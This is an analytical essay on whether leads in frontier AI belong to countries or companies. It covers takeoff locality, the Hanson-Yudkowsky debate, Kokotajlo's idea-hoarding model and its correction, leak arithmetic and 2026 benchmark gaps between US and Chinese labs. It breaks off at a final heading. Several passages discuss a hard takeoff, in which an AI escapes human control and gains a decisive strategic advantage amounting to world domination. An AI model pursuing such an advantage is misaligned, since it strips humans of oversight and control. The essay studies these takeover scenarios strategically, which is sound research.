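# Why leads in frontier AI may belong to countries rather than companies

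## What it means for a company or a country to lead in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. In late 2026 there are few such companies, and nearly all are American or Chinese. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models available to the public, though Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. The best Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, are some months behind. Chinese companies also release the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

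A handful of companies are competing to lead in AI, and so are the United States and China. A country's lead consists of what its companies and its government can do, but a country can stay ahead even if none of its companies stays ahead of the others. Suppose that three American companies overtake one another every few months and that no Chinese company catches any of them. Then no company has a lead worth much, but the United States has one that could last for years.

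Building a model takes researchers, ideas, data and training compute, which is the amount of computation used to train it. An idea here means anything that produces a better model from the same chips and data. Training starts with enormous quantities of data, mostly text and computer code. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network predicts the next fragment of text, a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and this repeats on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Researchers design the network, choose the data and its mixture, and decide how to grade the tasks. They often settle these questions with small experiments, many of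 which fail.

These inputs differ in how easily they move. Two companies can use the same idea at once, but they can't both use the full capacity of the same chip for training. A researcher can change employers in a few weeks, while a data centre stays where it was built.

Ideas can be codified or tacit. Codified knowledge is recorded in papers, code or model files, and a rival can copy it without meeting its author. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people seldom write down. For example, a paper might describe the training recipe that worked, while the engineer who ran the project also remembers the dozen recipes that failed and can save a new employer months by mentioning them.

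### Takeoff, and two ways to measure a lead

Leads matter most to people who expect a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) describes a hard takeoff as one in which an AI becomes superhumanly intelligent within a relatively short time and humans can no longer control it. Such an AI would quickly gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, an edge large enough for complete world domination. In a soft takeoff, the same change happens more gradually, and other people have time to react.

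The locality of a takeoff is how concentrated it is. If one company's AI starts improving itself and leaves everyone else behind, the takeoff is local to that company. If a dozen American companies advance roughly together while the rest of the world trails, it is local to a country. If a method discovered in California is in use in Shenzhen and Paris a month later, the takeoff is global. Both local and global takeoffs can be fast or slow.

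A lead can also be measured in either time or capability. A lead in time is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A lead in capability is how much better the leader's AI is at a given moment. Suppose company A has a model in January that can finish an eight-hour programming job, and company B gets there in July. A's lead in January was six months, but its lead in capability in July depends on how fast its models improve. If the length of job they can finish doubles every six months, they can finish sixteen-hour jobs by July, twice as long as B's model can. If it doubles every two months, they can finish sixty-four-hour jobs, eight times as long as B's model can.

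Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, applied the same conversion on a larger scale in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He took as a premise the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. Over the last three centuries, Kokotajlo argued, thirty years of progress has several times been enough for one great power to defeat the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace, thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years, so a lead of a few months could mean an enormous lead in capability.

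Readers disputed the history. Kokotajlo imagined the Germany of 1939 dropped into 1910, and one commenter replied that its tanks would run out of petrol, because the industry of 1910 could not supply enough fuel and steel of the quality they needed. A lead in capability therefore depends partly on the leader's surroundings. Also, when progress speeds up for everyone, the follower needs fewer months to cover the same ground, so one cannot assume that today's lead in months will hold during a takeoff. Kokotajlo later judged that one of the post's key arguments had an important flaw. Converting between time and capability is still useful, as long as one also asks how long the lead in time will be.

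### Could one small project outrun the world?

The argument about locality is older than the present industry. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated it on their shared blog between June and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

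Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to build better ones until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If anyone could have become an UberTool, it should have been this team, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

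Hanson then listed factors that decide how far the best of several competing firms will get ahead of the others. Information leaks shrink the gap, because rivals copy the best. Shared standards shrink it further, because firms that work the same way can make better use of each other's leaks. The gap also narrows when firms need each other's inputs or own large shares in each other. It widens when firms have very different resources, or when the quality of a design depends on a few crucial choices. Hanson thought that the transitions to farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than some earlier transitions, mainly because information had begun to leak much more easily. These factors are a decent first list of the channels that connect AI companies today, but Hanson was thinking about firms and never asked whether information leaks as easily to a firm in another country.

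Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added others. He cared most about recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He also expected improvements, and the further gains that built on them, to stay with the system that made them. AI programs in 2008 had incompatible designs, so a programmer could get raw data for a new system but could not buy what another program had learned and plug it in. An AI would likewise find it far easier to modify its own source code than to sell the modification to an AI with different code. Hanson understood him to mean that a single AI might within a few weeks go from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world.

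By December Hanson had decided that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", and he tied it to a distinction between architecture and content. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, architecture means a system's most important and least modular features, and content means the small modular pieces that developers can accumulate and share. If AI improves mostly by adding content, the whole sector might grow very fast, but it is hard to see how one project could get vastly ahead. That would require a dense sequence of powerful architectural insights. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million (2^20), and he thought even this would fall well short.

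On the narrow question of sharing, developments since 2008 support Hanson more than Yudkowsky. Frontier companies build on variants of one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets something very like the off-the-shelf learned content that Yudkowsky could not find in 2008. Recursivity is harder to judge because it depends on what happens once AI systems do most AI research. Shared architectures do not rule out a sudden break at that point.

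### Countries enter the argument

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky argued, and Hanson disputed, that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers had in the farming and industrial revolutions. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, so the vote didn't settle the question. In the summary that opens the forum thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson calls it quite unlikely that one AI team could find an architectural innovation strong enough to take it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks.

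That sentence depends heavily on the word "tiny". One commenter in the thread pointed out that Hanson's arguments do not apply to nation-states, which start with a large portion of the world's research resources and can keep secrets better, as they did with nuclear weapons. According to the commenter, Hanson argued separately that governments would be too stupid to notice the technology in time. He also regarded the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, as a wartime anomaly, and noted that attempts to restrict encryption and supercomputers had not worked for long. The commenter was much less confident of this than Hanson. Four years passed between the first American nuclear test and the first Soviet one, which would be a very long time in an intelligence explosion.

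Another participant in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* added that the law treats companies and countries differently. Companies such as Google and Apple keep trade secrets, accumulate know-how that others lack, and might gradually pull ahead if antitrust law didn't restrain them. Nothing equivalent restrains a government that pulls ahead of other governments, although other countries disapprove of expansionist ones.

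I find the nuclear comparison only half convincing. — 

As the commenter conceded, software is easier to steal than a bomb. A thief can copy a model file in hours, while a bomb programme needs plants that take years to build. The commenter also had in mind a secret government project, but competing private companies do most of the work behind the American lead of 2026. If the United States stays ahead, state secrecy is unlikely to be the whole reason.

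The distinction between companies and countries came up again in 2019, in comments on a post by Kokotajlo, which argued that a project that hoards its ideas could pull ahead even in a soft takeoff. Christiano agreed that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war handily, and he expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerates. He doubted that a company could. A company that refuses to sell its technology earns less, so it can buy less computing power and less access to other people's inventions, and it falls behind rivals that trade. To own more compute than everyone else combined, a project would already have to account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and at that point Christiano thought it should be called a coalition of states.

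Kokotajlo replied that AI companies can operate for years on investors' money, and that a government could go further by taxing the whole economy to pay for a secretive project. The two also disagreed about what drives progress, with Kokotajlo stressing rare, smart individuals who talk face to face and Christiano stressing compute, energy, data and other software. This disagreement matters here because conversation spreads tacit knowledge among people who live near each other, while compute gives an advantage to whoever can pay for it.

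Kokotajlo also gave a reason to doubt that countries can keep a lead. He recalled that England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thought whole economies were much leakier than single AI projects. That is probably true, but a country can leak a great deal and still lead, as long as its own companies learn what has leaked sooner than foreigners do.

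Another participant in the thread objected that a country's lead is not very interesting, because something almost as large as the world can often overpower the remainder. In the extreme case, everybody on Earth minus one person could take over from that one person. The objector's worry about AI was that an initially tiny entity might overpower everyone else. By the objector's rough numbers, a project that spends a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double in size some seventeen times to match the whole. A country with an eighth of the world economy would need three doublings, while even a company that spends fifty billion dollars a year would need about eleven.

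Kokotajlo answered that a takeover by a country would be alarming whether or not it was surprising, and compared it to Britain's nineteenth-century empire. He added that income is a poor guide to conquest, since Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's wealth and ruled it three years later, though he warned that he had not checked his figures. Both replies are fair, but the objection still holds as a point about evidence. Large countries start with more of everything, so we should expect some to lead for long periods even if ideas cross borders freely.

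### Two claims to test

The thesis that leads in frontier AI belong to countries rather than companies is really two claims, and they need separate tests.

The view that AI leads belong to countries combines two claims. The first is that company leads are short, which depends on the domestic lag, the time an advance takes to get from one company to its rivals in the same country. The second is that national leads last, which depends partly on the foreign lag, the time an advance takes to get from one country's companies to another's. Suppose the domestic lag is three months and the foreign lag is nine. If an American company finds a better training method in January, its American rivals have it by April and Chinese companies have it by October. From April to October, the advantage belongs to the country rather than to any one company. By October the method no longer gives anyone an edge,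 but if American companies have found three more by then, the United States is still ahead. A national lead of this kind lasts only while the country's companies keep making new advances.

Either claim can be false while the other is true. If the domestic and foreign lags are both three months, companies and countries lose their leads at the same time. If the domestic lag is two years, one company keeps its lead, and its country leads only because the company is there. A country with far more chips than its rivals might stay ahead even with a foreign lag of a few weeks, so a long national lead is, by itself, weak evidence that knowledge spreads more slowly across borders.

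## How the spread of ideas shortens a lead

The domestic and foreign lags both depend on how ideas spread from the company that finds them to everyone else. Kokotajlo's 2019 post on soft takeoff included a small model of this. He later found a mistake in the model that is more instructive than his original conclusion, because it shows how a company can learn more than its rivals every month and still lose its lead.

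### Hoarding and sharing

In the model, several projects research the same technology. Each finds ideas at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. A project can use its own ideas and all published ideas, but not the ideas another project hoards.

One project can pull ahead of the world without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo built the model to answer the common objection that it can't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading project finds 10 ideas a month and the second finds 9, and both hoard them, while the rest of the world finds 90 and publishes them all. The leader gains 100 ideas a month, the second project 99 and everybody else 90. The leader does less than a tenth of the world's research, yet it ends up knowing the most, and its margin over the second project grows by one idea a month. If ideas also help projects find further ideas,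 the margin grows faster.

Kokotajlo listed three ways a project's secret ideas can still reach rivals: insiders leak them, spies steal them, or the project sells something that rivals can copy. He expected leaks and spying to become only slightly more common even if progress sped up ten or a hundred times, since the leakers and spies would still be human. He thought outside funding could let a project go about five years without having to sell anything. In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early on, and the front-runner's one-year lead narrows to six months midway through the takeoff, when six months matters more than a year did at the start. He put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

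### The mistake

Kokotajlo withdrew this argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. The lead in time equals the lead in ideas divided by the number of ideas the follower gains each month. In the example above, the leader builds a 12-idea lead over a year, but the second project gains 99 ideas a month, so it needs less than four days to reach the leader's total at that point.

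He explained the difference with two identical cars that accelerate one after the other on the ramp to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but if the first car entered three seconds ahead, it is still three seconds ahead when both reach full speed. This is what happens when every project keeps all its ideas to itself. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources instead, the effect is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and supplies 90% of the first car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

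The same invented projects show how large the effect can be. Suppose the leader starts 300 ideas ahead, which is about three months at the second project's pace of 99 a month, and everyone, including the rest of the world, then starts finding ideas ten times faster. A year later the leader is 420 ideas ahead, a 40% larger lead. But the second project now gains 990 ideas a month and can cover that distance in 13 days, so the lead in time has fallen by more than 80%.

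Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead was in the twentieth century. One reader replied that the flaw in the post's argument made only a marginal difference and that its central claim still held. Kokotajlo agreed that a soft takeoff could still lead to a decisive strategic advantage, but thought his reasoning now pointed to "something close to the opposite conclusion".

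Another reader asked whether power would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and admitted that his model was "a bit janky" on this point. The question matters because a military might care much more about what its weapons can do today than about when the enemy will have them. But in the example, a lead of 420 ideas isn't necessarily worth more than the earlier lead of 300, because both projects have since learned over ten thousand ideas from the public pool, and these may have made some of the hoarded ones obsolete.

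The correction matters less for a leader that produces much of the world's progress itself. Kokotajlo guessed, without deriving the figure from the model, that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. A country can reach such a share more easily than a company can. If American companies learn mostly from one another and foreigners learn those ideas late, then nearly all of what advances one American company also advances its American rivals at the same time, but much of it doesn't reach foreign rivals until later.

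Even if ideas don't spread between countries, a lead measured in time can stay the same when progress speeds up greatly. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* (2026), an economics post about poor countries, compares them to cyclists who reach a downhill stretch after the leader. The gap in seconds stays fixed while the gap in metres grows. In the post's central scenario, developing countries automate their economies ten years after the frontier ones, a figure based on how long earlier technologies took to spread. But in its model, the lag also depends on how quickly machines get cheaper. A country with a tenfold cost disadvantage is about ten years behind if machine costs halve every three years, and just over three years behind if they halve every year. Faster progress can therefore shorten a lag even if ideas don't spread.

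### Two borders

Kokotajlo's model has no countries in it. The extension below adds them, purely as an illustration with invented numbers.

An idea starts out private to one company. After d months (the domestic lag), every AI company in the country can use it, and after f months (the foreign lag), foreign companies can too. The country's companies share the idea for f − d months before foreigners get it. If f is six months, they share it for five months when d is one month, but for only one month when d is five. The thesis that leads belong to countries therefore depends on d being much smaller than f.

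Suppose a company is 10 ideas ahead of its domestic rivals and 60 ahead of its foreign ones. Its domestic rivals already have 50 of those 60 ideas. If followers gain 10 ideas a month, from whatever source, the company leads its domestic rivals by one month and its foreign rivals by six. If followers instead gain 100 ideas a month and the gaps stay at 10 and 60 ideas, the leads shrink to about 3 days and 18 days. The national lead is still six times as long as the company's, but neither lead gives the leader much time to use it.

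A real company's private ideas are hard to count, but their usefulness can be estimated in months. *How useful is the information you get* (2026), a post by Buck and Anders for the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that access to a frontier company's private information is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is only a rough guide to d, because the estimate is for a well-connected safety researcher, who cares about different secrets than a competitor does. Buck and Anders also point out that two months of information might contain far more during an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo had missed this distinction between the number of months and the amount of information they contain.

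In the model, an idea is useful as soon as it arrives, but a company that learns a new training method may have to train a new AI model before it benefits. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as an example of how long such a run might take. Adding three months to both lags raises the domestic lag from one month to four and the foreign lag from six months to nine. The foreign lag is still five months longer, but it is now only a little more than twice the domestic lag, down from six times. Delays that affect every follower equally therefore bring the leads of companies and countries closer together in relative terms.

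Epoch AI also notes that leading companies read the academic literature and can copy followers, especially those that release open models. Kokotajlo's public pool allows for this, but a model in which only followers learn would make catching up look easier than it is.

Counting ideas also assumes that they have equal value. By that measure, a follower with 60 minor tricks would catch up with a leader that had found one new way to train models, which is absurd. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that each new line of research may begin with easy discoveries and then slow down. Progress would then come in bursts, and a company could be far ahead in one capability while trailing in another. Kokotajlo hadn't modelled this, but he doubted that it strongly contradicted his argument.

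### Do ideas spread faster when research does?

The tenfold example assumed that hoards stay the same size while everyone finds ideas ten times faster. That requires ideas to escape ten times faster too, which is uncertain. A report on artificial general intelligence from the research organisation RAND describes one view in which rivals always erode an early lead eventually, and the main uncertainty is how fast the technology spreads from its inventors to others.

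Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a way to work this out. In this economic model, a following country progresses partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the gap with the leader each month. A wide gap gives the follower more to copy, so it moves faster. If the leader and the follower's own research both keep a steady pace, the gap settles at the size where the follower's two sources of progress together match the leader's pace:

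gap = (leader's pace − pace of the follower's own research) ÷ share of the gap that diffusion closes each month

*Innovation and imitation*, a 2020 economic theory paper, models whole populations of firms that both innovate and imitate. In the model, the gap between leaders and followers stays bounded, but the followers don't all end up at the frontier, so a lead can last even when firms constantly copy each other.

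Gan's formula can reproduce the two-border example. Suppose the leader gains 10 ideas a month and each follower finds 4 through its own research. If diffusion closes the domestic gap at a rate of 60% a month and the foreign gap at 10%, the gaps settle at 10 and 60 ideas. Since the leader gains 10 ideas a month, its leads are again one month and six months.

If everyone's research and the diffusion of ideas both speed up tenfold, the gaps stay at 10 and 60 ideas and the leads shrink to days, as before. If research speeds up tenfold but diffusion keeps its old monthly rate, the gaps grow to 100 and 600 ideas and the leads stay at one month and six months. The second case is close to Kokotajlo's original scenario, in which leaks hardly speed up and leads in capability grow much larger, although in his scenario the lead in time shrinks by half.

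Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, argued over these two cases in 2025, in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo held that people leak, spy and take products apart at an ordinary human pace, however fast the leader's AI works. He added that once AI systems do the research, few or no humans will know the secrets. Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since those who copy start with extra clues, such as a finished product. It turned out that Davidson had assumed both sides had similarly capable AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed only the leader did. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if the followers had comparable AI.

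This has a consequence they did not draw. A company's domestic rivals in 2026 have AI about as good as its own, while its foreign rivals are some months behind. If better AI makes copying faster, the domestic lag should shrink more than the foreign one as research speeds up, and leads would become more national. This may not hold, because a foreign company that can rent the best American models may copy just as quickly.

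In Gan's model, a follower may take longer to catch a leader that has stopped than the usual lead suggests, because as it gets close it runs out of things to copy and has to rely on its own research. In the example, domestic rivals would need about a month and a half to catch a leader that had stopped, and foreign rivals about nine months. Gan calibrates the model to a follower that starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a stopped leader, which implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. Both durations come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 81% is derived from assumptions rather than measured. In a simpler version of the calculation, changing the initial lag from four months to eight lowers the share from 94% to 58%.

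### More holders, more leaks

So far we have treated d and f as independent, but the spread of ideas between domestic companies can shorten the foreign lag. Each company that learns an idea is another place from which it can leak abroad.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the *Lock down the labs* section of Situational Awareness (2024) that a spy after American AI secrets could "just go to any SF party". He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within one or two years. He was arguing for tighter security, so he had reason to stress the danger, but the mechanism is plausible because ideas that spread through gossip in San Francisco can also spread beyond it.

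Trade has a similar effect. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that competing American companies would rush to sell advanced AI and the products it makes possible to foreign customers, who could learn from what they bought. To prevent this, the government would have to block sales that make the country richer. A single company would find it easier to refuse trades that give away its advantage. Competition may therefore shorten the country's lead as well as the leading company's.

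An idea could leak abroad much sooner when more companies hold it. Suppose each company that holds an idea independently has a 5% chance of leaking it abroad each month. With one holder, the average wait for a leak is 20 months. With five, the chance that at least one leaks it in a given month is about 23%, and the average wait falls to 4.4 months. The chance that the idea hasn't leaked abroad after a year is 54% with one holder and about 5% with five.

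An idea usually starts with one company and reaches the others later. If four rivals all learn it after d months, the average wait for a foreign leak depends on d:

| Domestic lag | Average wait for a foreign leak |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.8 months |
| 3 months | 6.2 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months |
| Rivals never learn it | 20 months |

With a domestic lag of one month, the idea stays in the country for less than five months, though that is nearly five times as long as it stays in the company. With a domestic lag of a year, the country keeps the idea for longer, but only because one company does, and foreigners on average get it slightly before the domestic rivals. At this leak rate, a national lead can't be both long and much longer than the company's. It could be both if each company had only a 1% chance of leaking the idea each month, since five companies with the idea would then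 keep it at home for an average of 20 months.

These figures assume that leaks are independent, that every company is equally likely to leak, that the monthly risk never changes and that one leak is enough for foreigners to use the idea. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If the only danger were a supplier that works with all five companies, and it had a 5% monthly chance of exposing the idea, the average wait would be 20 months however many of the companies held it. But a new holder may have worse security than the company that found the idea, and five companies that constantly hire from one another may create routes for leaks that none would have alone. The calculation also leaves out the chance that foreigners find the idea themselves.

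It also doesn't count what the country gains from sharing. Suppose the country's companies find 10 ideas a month and each idea takes an average of 20 months to reach foreigners. At any time, the country then has about 200 ideas that foreigners lack. If sharing cuts the average to 6.2 months, the country has only about 62, unless its companies build on one another's work and find more. They would have to find ideas about three times as fast to get back to 200, and foreigners would still learn each idea after an average of 6.2 months.

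## How long company and national leads have lasted

In the first eight months of 2026, the second-best American company was on average one to two months behind the best, and the best Chinese company was about six months behind. Both figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score. Other estimates of the gap between the two countries range from a couple of weeks to eight months or more, and on some tests of real work the American companies are further apart than on the index.

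### From test scores to months

Benchmarks differ too much for a simple average. Five extra points on a hard mathematics test may mean more than twenty on an easy quiz, and few models have taken every test. The index therefore uses item response theory, a method from exam design. As the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the method estimates one number for each model, its capability, and two for each benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise as capability does. In the usual form of the equation:

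expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 155 should score 73%, and one at 160 should score 88%. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores fit the real ones as closely as possible.

Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

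Epoch AI converts scores into months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and counting the time since the best American model last scored at or below that level. It treats scores within one point as equal. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scores 157.3, on 16 July 2026. The first American model to beat that score by more than a point was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 158.6 and was released on 5 March. The gap on 16 July was therefore 133 days, or 4.4 months.

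This count measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, whereas a lead in time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two can differ a lot if either side changes pace. The analyst scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the first measure. But projecting the Chinese trend forward, scaling01 expected Chinese companies to need 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 without releasing it to the public.

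### China's distance from the frontier

Epoch AI found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap was never shorter than four months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

That analysis used models released up to December 2025. Repeating the daily count with Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026 gives an average gap of 6.0 months for the year to that date, with a range of 4.4 to 7.7. The American lead was slightly shorter than its earlier average but still substantial.

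The gap also depends heavily on the date it is measured. It grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, then drops. The gap was 7.1 months on 15 July. The release of Kimi K3 cut it to 4.4 months the next day, and by 1 September it had grown back to 5.9. The gap is therefore unusually short in the week of a strong Chinese release, which is when most people want to know what it is.

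Uncertainty in the scores also affects the estimated lead. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7. If the American scores stay fixed, Kimi K3 would be 5.3 months behind at the bottom of that range and 2.8 months behind at the top.

### Leads between American companies

The table below uses the same scores to show how long each leading model stayed ahead of other companies' models. Its rule is stricter than the daily count's because a follower has to score higher than the leader, not just nearly tie it.

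| Leading model | Released | First other American company to pass it | First Chinese company to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | Anthropic, 352 days | Alibaba, 555 days |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | Anthropic, 165 days | DeepSeek, 130 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Google, 103 days | Z.ai, 243 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | OpenAI, 23 days | Alibaba, 182 days |
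| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Anthropic, 47 days | None by 1 September, 131 days |

GPT-4 gave OpenAI a lead of almost a year over its American rivals, and no later model has had a lead nearly as long. The three most recent cases fit the thesis well, since American rivals took between three weeks and three and a half months to catch up, while Chinese companies took at least four months. The o1-mini case doesn't fit, because DeepSeek passed that model in January 2025 with its own reasoning model, R1, five weeks before Anthropic did.

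First place changed hands ten times between March 2023 and September 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The median stay in first place was 85 days, but OpenAI regained the lead five times and held it for about 80% of the period.

Applying Epoch AI's daily count to American companies shows that from January to September 2026, the second-best company was on average four weeks behind the best, and never more than 83 days. The average is sensitive to the one-point rule because some of the differences were tiny. Without the rule, it rises to 2.2 months, while the average Chinese gap rises only from 6.0 to 6.3 months. The national lead was therefore three to six times as long as the leading company's.

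This holds only for the top two American companies. Kimi K3 scored higher on the day Moonshot announced it than anything Google, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI had released. By the daily count, Google was 5.3 months behind the frontier, almost a month further back than Moonshot. Google's release schedule explains some of this gap, because it had not released a new top-tier model since February. Still, if being American were enough to learn the leaders' methods quickly, more than two American companies would probably be clearly ahead of the best Chinese one.

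Some individual rows of the table are also uncertain. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the 90% range for each model is more than six points wide. Gemini 3 Pro's 23-day lead depends on the edition of the scores. In the earlier edition, which Epoch AI used for its seven-month average, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points and GPT-5.2, including its Pro version, had 152.0, so OpenAI hadn't overtaken Google.

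### Why estimates of the national gap disagree

DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. The company estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months, while the US government's AI testing centre estimated about eight. They could have reached different estimates even if they rated the model similarly, because the frontier advances in steps and the estimated gap depends on how near ties are treated. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly less than GPT-5. If that counts as a tie, V4 Pro was 6.5 months behind when it came out; otherwise, it was 8.5 months behind.

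Estimates of the American lead varied more widely after Kimi K3's release. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months. Nathan Lambert, of the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Ryan Fedasiuk, of the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported his view under a headline that put the gap at a couple of weeks.

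Treating close rankings as ties can produce an estimated gap of a couple of weeks. Kimi K3 came third on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, as the risk analysis firm RANE (2026) noted. It scored slightly below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was seven days old. If Kimi K3 was as good as these models, it was one to five weeks behind. But a slightly lower score can mean a month or more of progress. scaling01 compared Kimi K3 with older American models on the same index and found a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

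That is still about a third of the gap on Epoch AI's index, and the choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. scaling01 estimates that agent tasks and short programming problems, on which Chinese models do well, make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 came first in a ranking where people judge web pages built by models, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. On FrontierMath it was also behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Kimi K3 was therefore ahead of the American frontier in one skill and more than seven months behind in another, so any single figure for the gap depends on how much weight each skill gets.

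Other estimates are percentages, which are harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported a gap of 2.7% on a leaderboard.

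A small percentage gap in scores doesn't imply a short lag. On the day of its release, Kimi K3 was 5.2 points, or about 3%, behind Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. If Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 50 instead of 150 and lowered every other score by 100 too, the gap would be 8%, but Kimi K3 would be the same number of months behind. Leaderboard ratings have a similar problem. Kimi K3's 48-point win in web pages was also about 3%, but on the Elo scale that such rankings usually use, it means people would prefer its page about 57% of the time. On tests with a maximum score, the percentage gap can also shrink just because the leader has little room left to improve.

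Even Epoch AI's own estimates differ. In a comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months and 8 points since January 2026. That is shorter than the six months above, even though most leading Chinese models are open-weight. At the usual 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier rose faster than usual early in 2026, which shortens the lag for any given number of points. The comparison also covers different models and uses an earlier edition of the scores. I would treat each of these estimates as uncertain by at least two months.

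### The companies in autumn 2026

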